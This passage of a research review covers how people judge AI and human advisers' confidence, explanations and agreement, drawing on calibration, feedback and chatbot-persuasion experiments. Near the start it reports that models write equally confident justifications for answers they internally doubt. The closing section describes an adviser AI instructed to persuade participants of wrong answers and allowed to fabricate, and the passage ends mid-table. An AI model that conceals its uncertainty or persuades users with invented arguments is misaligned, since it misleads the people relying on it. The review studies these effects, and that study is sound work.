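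The overestimation may partly reflect the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But this can't explain the low AUC, because adding the same amount to every rating would leave the AUC unchanged. All three models are also several generations old. Readers could not overestimate a more accurate model by as much, but they would still have to find its remaining errors.

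Participants' own answers support the same conclusion. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%. These averages suggest that participants followed about 86% of the models' right answers and 78% of the wrong ones, a d′ of roughly 0.3. They could tell slightly better than chance which answers to doubt, but the answers they gave instead were no more accurate.

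Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model with useful internal confidence writes explanations that conceal it. First, models are trained on human preferences, and people who compare answers tend to favour long, detailed ones. Second, a model generates text one piece at a time, so once it has given an answer, the most probable continuation is an argument for that answer. The second effect would be especially strong in this experiment because the instruction to explain came with the answer already filled in, so an answer the model had rated at 46% would receive the same kind of justification as one rated at 95%.

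### Longer explanations

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. Depending on the model, the long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version had no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

Readers judged answers more likely to be correct when they came with a short explanation than with none, and more likely still when the explanation was long. The explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and a statistical comparison favoured no difference.

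Both AUCs are lower than the roughly 0.59 for ordinary explanations because the experimenters varied the wording between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" without regard to whether the answer was right. Those words did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and paying attention to them would have partly masked any clue in the explanation itself.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

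The wording strongly influenced readers, who were most confident when the explanation began "I am sure" and least confident when it began "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if a model used each phrase only when its internal confidence justified it. For GPT-3.5, they settled on "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that.

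The researchers simulated such a system rather than testing it on participants. Each question had been shown in every wording, but to different people, so the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording fit the rule. In these ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUCs of .65 to .69. This closed about one third to two thirds of the gap between readers and models.

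Those figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the researchers picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. The AUC for GPT-3.5 was .694 with the best cut-offs and .649 when averaged over every pair they tried, which is still above the .589 for ordinary explanations. A supplementary experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, produced similar gains.

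In the multiple-choice experiments, though, better discernment did not make participants right more often on the questions where wording and confidence matched. Learning that "velocity" is probably wrong still leaves three options, and most participants didn't know enough to choose among them. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask a colleague, which the experiments did not allow.

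Participants also could not find out whether the wording was informative, and it wasn't in the experiment as they experienced it. People who used a model with informative wording for weeks might come to rely on the wording more than these participants did, or might stop noticing it.

### Separating fluency, confidence and argument

Most of these comparisons change more than one thing. When GPT-3.5 was asked to explain why it was not sure about the carts, it gave different reasons as well as using a different tone. For example, it wrongly suggested that two carts stuck together might be moving in different directions. Readers who lost confidence in that answer may have been responding to the doubtful tone, the doubtful reasoning or both.

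| Comparison | Fluency | Stated confidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and Schwarz: clear or faint colours | Varies | Same | None |
| McGlone and Tofighbakhsh: rhyme or no rhyme | Varies | Same | None |
| Steyvers and colleagues: "sure" or "not sure", without reasons | Nearly the same | Varies | None |
| Steyvers and colleagues: ordinary explanation rewritten as more or less sure | Nearly the same | Varies | Largely the same |
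| Steyvers and colleagues: "sure" or "not sure", with reasons | May vary | Varies | Varies |
| Steyvers and colleagues: long or short explanation | May vary | Same opening phrase | Varies in amount |

The evidence for an effect of stated confidence is the cleanest because two of the comparisons change little else. The effect of length is real but harder to interpret, since longer explanations contain more reasons as well as more words. If readers had weighed those extra reasons, we would expect them to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they did not. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants processed the explanations shallowly.

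No comparison in the table varies only the quality of the argument. A comparison that did would need sound and unsound explanations of equal length, polish and certainty.

### Do better explanations help?

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the content of an explanation, but its readers were language models instead of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote plain-language explanations of 60 weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use. In earlier work, explanations produced this way had scored above 4 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence. The two models then acted as judges in five tasks.

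In the first task, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 42% of the time when they had the data behind the forecast and 39% when they also had the explanation, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations did not improve accuracy on the other four tasks either. A control with placebo text indicated that the judges became more confident because there was text to read, whatever its content. When the forecasting system received unusual data that it could not handle, judges who read an explanation were worse at spotting the unreliable forecasts. Whether explanations would have the same effect on people is an open question.

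Some evidence from people supports this, including two studies cited by Lukassen and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people accept more wrong AI recommendations without improving the team's results. Shymanski and colleagues (2025) found that participants were as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. Being satisfied with an explanation is different from relying on it, but this finding does suggest that people's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to its value.

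Knowledgeable readers under pressure do better, though they still respond to some of the wrong features. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed in teams with AI partners. On one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then made its final decision. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team answered nitrogen, which is correct. One system reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and suggested carbon with 93% confidence. The other suggested nitrogen with 87% confidence, and the team kept its answer.

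Across 1,440 such decisions, teams with AI did better than either the people or the AI systems alone. They more often missed a correct suggestion (3.9%) than gave up a right answer for a wrong one (1.7%). When people and AI disagreed, the systems' confidence scores were almost useless for deciding who was right.

Gor and colleagues also compared the features of explanations that accompanied correct answers with those that accompanied trust. Coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question predicted that the AI was right, but players trusted more superficial features, such as quotations and a surface resemblance to the question. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. Discernment also requires teams to keep right answers, and an explanation that led them to abandon those too would merely be persuasive. The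 researchers also did not assign explanations at random, so systems that cited clues may have differed in other ways.

Explanations are more promising when they let readers compare the system's reasoning with their own. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites work by von Zahn and colleagues (2025) in which explanations improved people's judgment of when to delegate to an AI system, provided that they showed how the system's reasoning differed from the person's. Koch contrasts these with merely fluent explanations, which readers can easily mistake for their own understanding. In experiments by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) that Koch also reviews, people who used a language model on logic problems scored about three points higher than a comparison group but overestimated their own scores by about four. Those experiments did not vary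 fluency, so they can't show that it caused the overestimation.

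## Can feedback teach people to correct an adviser's stated confidence?

People can learn to correct an adviser's stated confidence from outcome feedback, which tells them the right answer after they have decided. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which each person had a single AI adviser whose confidence, once understood, revealed nearly all its mistakes. In two other experiments, people had at least as much practice, but their advisers' confidence was a much weaker clue to mistakes, and people corrected for it only partly or not at all.

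### Fifty rounds with one AI

Li and Steyvers recruited 200 people for an online task that took about nine minutes. In each of 50 rounds, a participant watched coloured dots for one second and then saw which colour an AI system had picked as the most numerous, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and was immediately told the answer. Each correct judgment earned one cent. There were actually equally many dots of each colour, and the AI was counted as right half the time, so participants could beat chance only by working out how its confidence related to whether it was right.

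Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI. The first two numeric columns below give the median confidence that the experiment's settings imply. The last two show how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| AI's confidence | When AI is right | When AI is wrong | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
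| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first. By the end they accepted only 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones, so they had become more discerning, not just warier. Participants with the standard AI also became more discerning. They went from accepting 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones to 90% and 18%, which raises d′, the measure of discernment, from about 0.6 to 2.2. Their general readiness to accept answers hardly changed.

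Participants found it much harder to learn to use the reversed AI. They began below chance because they took its confidence at face value. By the end they averaged 69% correct, but that average combines people who learned with people who did not. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they got no more than 60% right over the last 20 rounds. In the reversed condition 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

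### A model of the learning

To explain these results, Li and Steyvers modelled how a participant translates the AI's stated confidence, c, into a perceived accuracy, v, which is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

The fraction c/(1 − c) is the AI's confidence expressed as odds. A confidence of 90% gives odds of 9 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 2.20, and a confidence of 50% gives even odds, whose logarithm is 0. The number b is therefore the participant's baseline trust, which applies even when the AI is only 50% sure, and w is the participant's sensitivity to confidence. Someone who takes confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1, someone who ignores it has w = 0, and someone who treats high confidence as a bad sign has a negative w.

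Feedback changes both numbers through the prediction error, δ = g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

new b = b + α · δ

new w = w + α · δ · log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rate α sets the size of each step. Psychologists call this update rule the Rescorla–Wagner rule and first used it to explain conditioning. Under this rule, people learn more from a surprising outcome than from an expected one, and they learn nothing about w from an answer given at 50% confidence.

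Li and Steyvers estimated that participants started, on average, with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, which means they expected an answer given at 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. For an answer given at 90%, the right-hand side of the first equation is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which corresponds to a perceived accuracy of 0.89. If this answer is wrong and the learning rate is 0.18, the centre of the researchers' starting assumptions, the prediction error is −0.89, so b falls by 0.16 to 0.44 and w falls by 0.35 to 0.34. For the next answer given at 90%, the sum is 1.18 and perceived accuracy drops to 0.76.

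After the AI makes a confident error, trust in an answer it gives at 10% confidence rises from 0.29 to 0.43. The error makes the AI look less accurate, but it also makes its confidence look less meaningful, so low confidence is no longer such a bad sign.

That second lesson would be unhelpful with an AI that merely overstates its confidence, and participants mostly did not learn it. The full model has separate learning rates for b and w, and for right and wrong answers. In the overconfident condition, the AI's mistakes had a large effect on baseline trust (a rate of 0.46) and very little effect on sensitivity to confidence (0.05). At those rates, the mistake in the example lowers trust in a 90% answer to 0.82 and in a 50% answer from 0.65 to 0.55. The participant trusts the AI less at every confidence level but still trusts its more confident answers more.

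Over 50 rounds, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. With the reversed AI, the people who learned ended with a w of −2.15, while the non-learners ended at 0.01. The non-learners had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one. The two groups adjusted their baseline trust at similar speeds, but the learners revised w much faster after the AI's mistakes, with a learning rate of 0.50 compared with 0.015 for the non-learners.

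### An unusually revealing adviser

In the other three conditions, including the overconfident one, w rose from 0.45–0.65 to 2.7–2.9. People learned to pay more attention to the AI's confidence, which was sensible because it was highly informative. The experiment's settings imply that the standard AI was right about 96% of the time when it gave 60% confidence and about 4% of the time when it gave 40%. The overconfident AI was right about 95% of the time when it gave 80% confidence and about 1% of the time when it gave 60%. Someone who understood the pattern perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

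With such an AI, people only need to find the right cut-off, rather than translate each figure into a probability. For the overconfident AI, this means accepting answers given at 80% or more and rejecting the rest. The AUC, a measure of resolution, was above 0.99, compared with about 0.75 for the internal confidence of the language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. The experiment shows people can learn to correct badly scaled confidence, but it therefore probably overstates how well they would do with a chatbot.

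### Two advisers who disagree

The result was different in a study with a weaker clue and a harder choice. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) tested whether people correct for each adviser's bias when two advisers contradict each other. Suppose one adviser is 85% sure of "left" and another is 75% sure of "right". If only the first overstates its confidence, always by 15 points, its 85% should be read as 70%, and "right" is more likely to be correct.

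The 60 participants first watched two fictional advisers search for an alien in one of two pictures. Each adviser moved a slider left or right, further from the centre when more confident, and then the alien's true position appeared. There were 120 rounds, and after every 30 a summary showed each adviser's number of correct answers and average confidence. Participants then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures or receiving feedback. The two advisers disagreed every time.

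Each participant did this with two pairs of advisers. In the main test, a calibrated adviser appeared with an equally accurate one who was either underconfident or overconfident. In one of the comparison tests, the advisers were equally confident but one was more accurate. Stanciu and Fiser estimated how much more confident than its rival an adviser had to be before people preferred its answer. A negative estimate means people preferred the adviser even when it was somewhat less confident.

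| Adviser | Rival | Best lead to require (points) | Lead people required (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Underconfident | 15 | −4 |
| Calibrated | Overconfident | −15 | 0 |
| More accurate | Less accurate | −15 | −13 |

People made almost the full correction for a difference in accuracy, so they had been paying attention and could apply what they had learned to single bets. But they did not correct for miscalibration. When one adviser was underconfident, they adjusted slightly in the wrong direction, favouring the calibrated adviser, who had sounded surer during the first stage. With an overconfident adviser, they took stated confidence at face value on average, though individuals varied widely.

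One plausible reason is that the summaries displayed accuracy directly. To detect miscalibration, participants had to compare each adviser's accuracy with its average confidence, then work out what the gap meant for the next answer. The slider may have made this harder because it had labels such as "Definitely left" instead of numbers. Stanciu and Fiser told participants to read distance on the scale as proportional to the probability of being right, but they acknowledge that some may have read it differently.

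Participants also matched their confidence too closely to that of the adviser they followed, taking almost no account of how sure the other adviser was of the opposite answer. Stanciu and Fiser point out that this could make overconfidence grow as information passes from person to person.

Calibration had some influence. When asked whom they would rather work with in future, 77% chose the calibrated adviser over the underconfident one, and 60% chose the overconfident adviser over the calibrated one, though the second result could have been due to chance. Stanciu and Fiser conclude that greater confidence appeals to people more when it is justified, but they want a replication before ruling out the simpler explanation that people follow the more confident adviser and judge accuracy imprecisely.

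### Seven advisers and a first answer of one's own

In both of those experiments, participants had no useful knowledge of their own. Zonca and colleagues studied the more usual case, in which people weigh advice against their own answer. Participants in the dot-direction task met five advisers besides the two with informative and uninformative confidence. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, one was 20 points less accurate, one was 20 points more confident, one was 20 points less confident, and one matched the participant in every respect. The researchers compared participants' use of advice with that of a Bayesian model, which made the best possible decision from the information available in each round.

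The first experiment, with 46 participants, relied on feedback alone. Advice raised average accuracy from 42% to 51%, but people moved only 36% of the way towards it, even though the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants.

Advisers with high average confidence had more influence than they deserved. The researchers estimated that being 20 points more confident increased an adviser's weight by about 0.056, almost as much as being 20 points more accurate (0.058). People discounted the stated confidence of advisers who were always very confident, but only about 40% as much as the Bayesian model did. They also paid too little attention to whether an adviser was more or less confident than usual in a given round, which is the part of confidence that can reveal a mistake.

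After each block of 54 rounds, participants estimated the adviser's average confidence when right and when wrong. Their estimates did not differ reliably between the adviser whose confidence was informative and the one whose confidence was unrelated to accuracy. They still responded somewhat more to the adviser's confidence when it was a better guide than their own. They also mistakenly believed that the adviser with informative confidence was more accurate than they were, so they had apparently noticed that this adviser was useful without working out why.

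In the second experiment, telling people about each adviser's accuracy and confidence brought their overall weighting of advice no closer to the ideal than in the first, which suggests that the problem was not simply a lack of this knowledge. Before each adviser, 43 new participants saw a screen with the adviser's accuracy, its average confidence, and a graph of its confidence when right and when wrong, along with the same information about themselves. This time people could tell the advisers apart, but they still moved only 35% of the way on average and still gave too much weight to high average confidence. They clearly improved only in how they responded when the adviser was more confident than they were.

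Zonca and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to people's preference for their own judgment and to difficulty applying general knowledge about an adviser to a particular answer. In the first experiment, people's accuracy fell 12 points short of the model's with the most accurate adviser, 8 points short with the adviser whose confidence was informative, and 3 points short with the overconfident adviser, though this last gap could have been due to chance. In this setting, ignoring good advice reduced accuracy more than trusting misplaced confidence did.

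People also varied greatly in how well they used advice. The best third gained 13 points of accuracy on average, while the worst third gained almost nothing from most advisers. People whose confidence was a poor guide to their own accuracy used advice less well, even after the researchers accounted for their skill at the task.

### Why the experiments disagree

The amount of practice can't explain the difference, because the people who learned best had the fewest rounds per adviser. The experiments differ in several other ways, most strikingly in how well the advisers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The resolution measure R can be at most a(1 − a), where a is the adviser's accuracy, and reaches that maximum when the separation is perfect. The last column gives each adviser's R as a share of the maximum, estimated from the published settings.

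| Experiment | Rounds with feedback per adviser | Feedback while using the advice | Participant answers first | Share of maximum resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Steyvers | 50 | Yes | No | About 92% |
| Stanciu and Fiser, main test | 120 | No | No | About 5% |
| Zonca and colleagues, over- and underconfident advisers | 54 | Yes | Yes | About 5% |

When confidence almost perfectly reveals mistakes, a person who misreads it is often wrong and soon notices. When it explains only 5% of the difference between right and wrong answers, a person learns very little from one result. If an adviser is right 70% of the time at one level of confidence and 80% at another, the 70% level will still do better in many runs of ten answers. People would need a long record to detect the pattern and would gain little by using it.

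Resolution is probably only part of the explanation. Zonca and colleagues' most informative adviser had about half the maximum resolution, and people still underused its confidence. They could rely on their own answers instead, which participants in the dot-counting task could not do. Stanciu and Fiser's participants had to put two advisers on a common scale instead of finding a cut-off for one, and because they received no feedback on their bets, they could not discover that their method was costing them money. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

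### Optimism that survives feedback

People can be slow to learn even how often an adviser is right, which is simpler than learning to correct the adviser's stated confidence. In *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, Leong and Zaki (2017) showed 26 people three financial advisers predicting whether a stock would rise or fall. The advisers gave no confidence figures and were right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Participants bet before each prediction on whether it would be right, then saw the result. Over 36 rounds with each adviser, they bet on the best adviser in 84% of rounds, the worst in 23%, and the middle one in 67%, even though the middle one was right only half the time.

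Those bets cost nothing on average, since a bet either way on a coin toss wins half the time. The next stage gives better evidence of a mistake. Participants predicted a different stock themselves, using its past movements as a helpful guide, but still followed the coin-toss adviser's recommendation 68% of the time, which reduced their earnings.

Leong and Zaki attribute the optimism to a favourable first impression and confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits existing beliefs. Participants' initial belief about an adviser's expertise was about 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their model, someone with that belief counts an adviser's mistake as 88% a mistake and 12% a success. The discount grows as the belief becomes more extreme. This model fitted 19 of the 26 participants better than one with unbiased learning, in which the initial optimism would have faded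 after about 20 rounds.

First impressions of advisers are easy to manipulate. In a second experiment, 30 people saw star ratings that supposedly reflected the advisers' past performance. Two advisers were both right half the time, but one had three stars and the other had two. Despite feedback on every prediction, people bet on the three-star adviser 76% of the time and on the two-star adviser 42% of the time. In a third experiment, the ratings came from earlier participants, who passed on and exaggerated the original optimism.

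This seems to conflict with the dot-counting experiment, in which people learned readily from an overconfident AI's mistakes. The results may differ because a coin-toss adviser's successes and failures follow no pattern, so people can easily dismiss a mistake as bad luck. That is harder to do when an AI is wrong nearly every time it gives 60% confidence.

People's reported beliefs about AI systems also change less than feedback warrants. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people did ten rounds each of grammar checking, trip planning and answering questions about pictures. In each round, they either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. On average, their estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as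 far as Bayes' theorem implied.

The benchmark treats a person's initial belief p as if it came from S earlier answers. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the new belief should be

(S · p + c) / (S + c + f)

Someone who starts at 70% and gives that belief the weight of ten earlier answers should drop to 7/11, or 64%, after one mistake. Half that change would be about three points.

Beliefs can change by half the expected amount on average without anyone making half-sized changes. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same 7,200 rounds and found that the reported belief did not change in 67.3% of them. Across all the rounds they could analyse, the slope relating actual changes to Bayesian ones was 0.494, but it was 0.949 among the reports that changed. Leaving out every round without movement is bound to make people look more responsive, so the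 second figure does not show that people reason almost perfectly whenever they change their minds.

People who leave their reports unchanged may still have learned something, since someone whose belief has dropped by three points may not bother to move a slider. But some unchanged reports probably do reflect a failure to learn. People whose reports never moved had seen results as surprising as everyone else's, yet their reports were on average 29.5 points away from the AI's true accuracy at both the start and end of each task. The others' average error fell from 30.5 to 21.1 points.

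The two explanations call for different kinds of feedback. If people learn a little from every result, more results will eventually correct them. If most results don't change their minds, a running total of right and wrong answers might work better, and the reanalysis suggests testing this. However, Stanciu and Fiser's participants received such totals and still failed to correct for miscalibration.

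### Does the learning last or carry over?

Nobody appears to know whether people who learn to correct for an adviser's stated confidence keep doing so. Li and Steyvers note that their experiment took place in a single session and did not test whether the learning faded or transferred to other tasks. The experiment also gave immediate feedback, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for medical or legal advice may not learn the outcome for months, if ever.

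The evidence that general trust carries over is better. Leong and Zaki's participants learned about advisers on one stock and used those impressions, including their unjustified faith in the coin-toss adviser, when predicting another. Biswas and colleagues found that trust also spreads between quite different tasks. When a person's final belief about the AI in one task was 10 points higher, their starting belief in the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

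Biswas and colleagues regard a complete reset as the rational benchmark, since the tasks were unrelated. That may be too strict, because a system that does one thing well is often good at others. But in this experiment the simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, so experience with one task was a poor guide to the next. Someone who had just watched it fail at grammar would tend to start the picture task with too little trust. The effect may extend to other systems, since Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

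An update to a system can make what people have learned about it obsolete. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Users may also not know about the change. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) notes that people can detect subtle changes in a system's behaviour, but mainly in controlled settings where they also see explanations of the model.

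An update can make a system more accurate but still leave its users worse off. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) calls an update compatible with a user's trust if the new version is still right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. Suppose a system improves from 80% to 90% accuracy but starts making mistakes on a type of question it used to answer reliably. Users who have learned to accept those answers without checking may miss the new mistakes.

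The definition concerns right and wrong answers, but a change in stated confidence could do similar damage. Suppose someone has learned to correct for the overconfident AI in the dot-counting task by accepting only answers given at 80% confidence or more. They would judge about 97% of its answers correctly. If an update replaced it with the underconfident AI, which is equally accurate and equally good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, a person using the same rule would reject nearly every right answer, and their score would fall to about 51%. They would probably notice that high confidence had become rare, but without feedback they could not tell whether the AI had become less accurate or only less confident.

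## What do people learn when nobody tells them who was right?

Without outcome feedback, people can still learn something about an adviser from how often it agrees with them. Two people who are both usually right will usually give the same answer, whereas someone who is guessing will match either of them only by luck. People use this clue, but it works only over many answers and fails on subjects they know little about. In the most direct test with a chatbot, people who got no feedback followed an AI that had been wrong every time about as readily as one that had been right every time.

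### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Suppose that every question has two options, that a person is right with probability p, and that an adviser is right with probability q. If their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions (both are right on 56% and both are wrong on 6%), and with an adviser who tosses a coin on 50%. If the person's accuracy is p and the adviser's is q, their rate of agreement is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q, so each extra point of adviser accuracy adds 2p − 1 points of agreement. That is 0.4 points at p = 0.7 and zero at p = 0.5, where every adviser agrees with the person half the time. When p is below 0.5, as with trick questions, better advisers agree with the person less often than worse ones.

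The last column of the table shows roughly how many questions a person would need to answer with each adviser for the expected gap between the two agreement rates to reach twice its standard error. Two standard errors is a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with an 80% accurate adviser | Agreement with a coin-toss adviser | Questions needed with each |
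|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (as good as feedback) | 80% | 50% | 18 |
| 90% | 74% | 50% | 31 |
| 70% | 62% | 50% | 135 |
| 60% | 56% | 50% | 550 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The method therefore works best for people who least need advice. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) point out in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that it also makes good advisers look worse than they are. Someone who treated the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy would estimate that the adviser who is right 80% of the time is right only 62% of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people's habit of discounting advice that conflicts with their own view may be a by-product of judging advisers this way.

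People can do better by giving more weight to agreement on questions where they feel sure. Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time is right on 90% of the questions they feel sure about and 50% of the rest, with equal numbers of each. The person learns nothing from agreement on the unsure questions. On the sure ones, the two advisers agree with the person 74% and 50% of the time. By counting only the sure questions, the person could tell the advisers apart after about 60 questions in total instead of 135. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. It works only if the person's confidence has some resolution.

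Shared errors are a more serious problem. If a person is right on a share p of questions and an adviser repeats a share y of the person's mistakes, agreement overstates the adviser's accuracy by (1 − p)(2y − 1). An adviser who echoes a person who is right 70% of the time agrees on every question but is right only 70% of the time. An adviser may share a person's mistakes because both read the same news sources, or because the adviser tailors answers to what the person already believes.

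### Learning whom to trust

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea in a judge–adviser experiment with virtual advisers. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots and gave their confidence with each answer. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Half of the participants learned whether their final answer was right.

In the first experiment, 46 participants encountered each of four advisers about 100 times. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. One adviser in each pair was always right when it said "I'm sure", while the other said it regardless of whether it was right. Participants gave more weight to the more accurate advisers and to those whose confidence was informative. The researchers found no reliable difference between participants who received feedback and those who didn't, although with groups of 23 they could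 easily have missed a modest one.

Knowing which adviser to trust is different from knowing when to trust a given adviser. With feedback, participants responded more strongly to an adviser's "I'm sure" when that adviser's confidence was informative. Without feedback, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

A second experiment, also with 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant's first answer only 60% of the time, and another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. Without feedback, participants rated the agreeing advisers as more competent and did not reliably rate the accurate ones higher. Accuracy still increased an adviser's influence on their decisions, but agreement increased it more. Agreeing advisers had some extra influence even among people who could see how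 often each adviser was right.

The third experiment tested whether participants' confidence matters as well as agreement. Its three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but one agreed more when the participant was sure and another agreed more when the participant was unsure. Without feedback, the adviser who backed confident answers had more influence than the one whose agreement did not depend on confidence. With feedback, people rated the adviser who backed confident answers below the one who supported them when they were right but unsure, which was sensible because support is more useful to someone in doubt.

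Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of people who judge each other by this method. When members had no feedback and started with different biases, they came to trust those who shared their biases. If they also used that trust to choose whom to consult, the biases persisted.

### Choosing an adviser

People outside the laboratory often choose their advisers. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments in which 360 participants tried out two advisers and then chose between them on each question. Some participants did the dots task. Others answered questions about when historical events happened, with or without feedback. The table shows how often they chose the first adviser named in each row, where 50% means no preference.

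| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

In both tasks, people without feedback preferred advisers who agreed with them, but they preferred accurate advisers only in the dots task. The formula suggests that more accurate advisers agreed with participants more often, but that the difference was too small to notice in the dates task. Participants were right 71% of the time about dots, so the more accurate adviser agreed with them about 8 percentage points more often than the less accurate one, or five more times over 60 rounds. They were right only 59% of the time about dates, so the gap was 4 points, or about half an agreement over 15 questions.

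The bottom row is more encouraging. People without feedback did not consistently choose an agreeing adviser over an accurate one, although Jaquiery and Yeung had expected them to. Choices varied widely around the average, with some participants always choosing the accurate adviser and others always choosing the agreeing one. People with feedback clearly preferred the accurate adviser.

### Agreement with an AI system

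Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge AI systems in the same way. In the first of three experiments, 301 online workers predicted, without feedback, whether speed daters would want to meet their date again. They began with 20 cases that people in a pilot study tended to feel sure about. An AI system agreed with the majority view in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but it was right in 70% of them for every group. Participants then judged ten harder cases, with the same AI predictions for every group.

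People followed their AI more on the later cases, and thought it more accurate and competent, if it had agreed with them more often earlier. They followed it more whether it was right or wrong. Agreement had raised their general trust in the AI, even though it was no better than other people's.

In the next experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants after the first 20 cases that the AI had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, participants' reliance on the AI depended on that figure, and their past agreement with it no longer had a reliable effect. Knowing the overall accuracy helps people better judge how much to trust the AI in general, but Lu and Yin point out that it may also lead them to ignore useful information in their own disagreements with the AI.

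When an AI agrees with people on cases they find hard, they seem to become more confident in their own judgement rather than rely more on the AI. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. The 15 practice cases included ten hard ones, and the AI agreed with each participant on nine, five or one of those ten. The amount of agreement had little effect on how much people relied on the AI afterwards. Agreement would have been a poor guide to the AI's accuracy anyway, because participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases. But without feedback, those whose AI had agreed with them more often became more confident in their own predictions.

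### Five conversations with a persuasive AI

Those advisers only gave answers, but a chatbot can also argue for its answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied what people learn from a series of conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered each question again after discussing it.

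The researchers assigned the adviser a side on each question, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. Depending on the condition, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. It always agreed with the participant's initial answer on exactly two of the four, so participants could not tell how accurate it was from how often it agreed with them. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's answer.

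The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question. In the first three experiments, the AI was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the company has since retired. The fourth used GPT-5.

| Experiment | Average confidence in own answer | Feedback | Adviser right so far | Right half the time | Wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
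| 2: AI conversation | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
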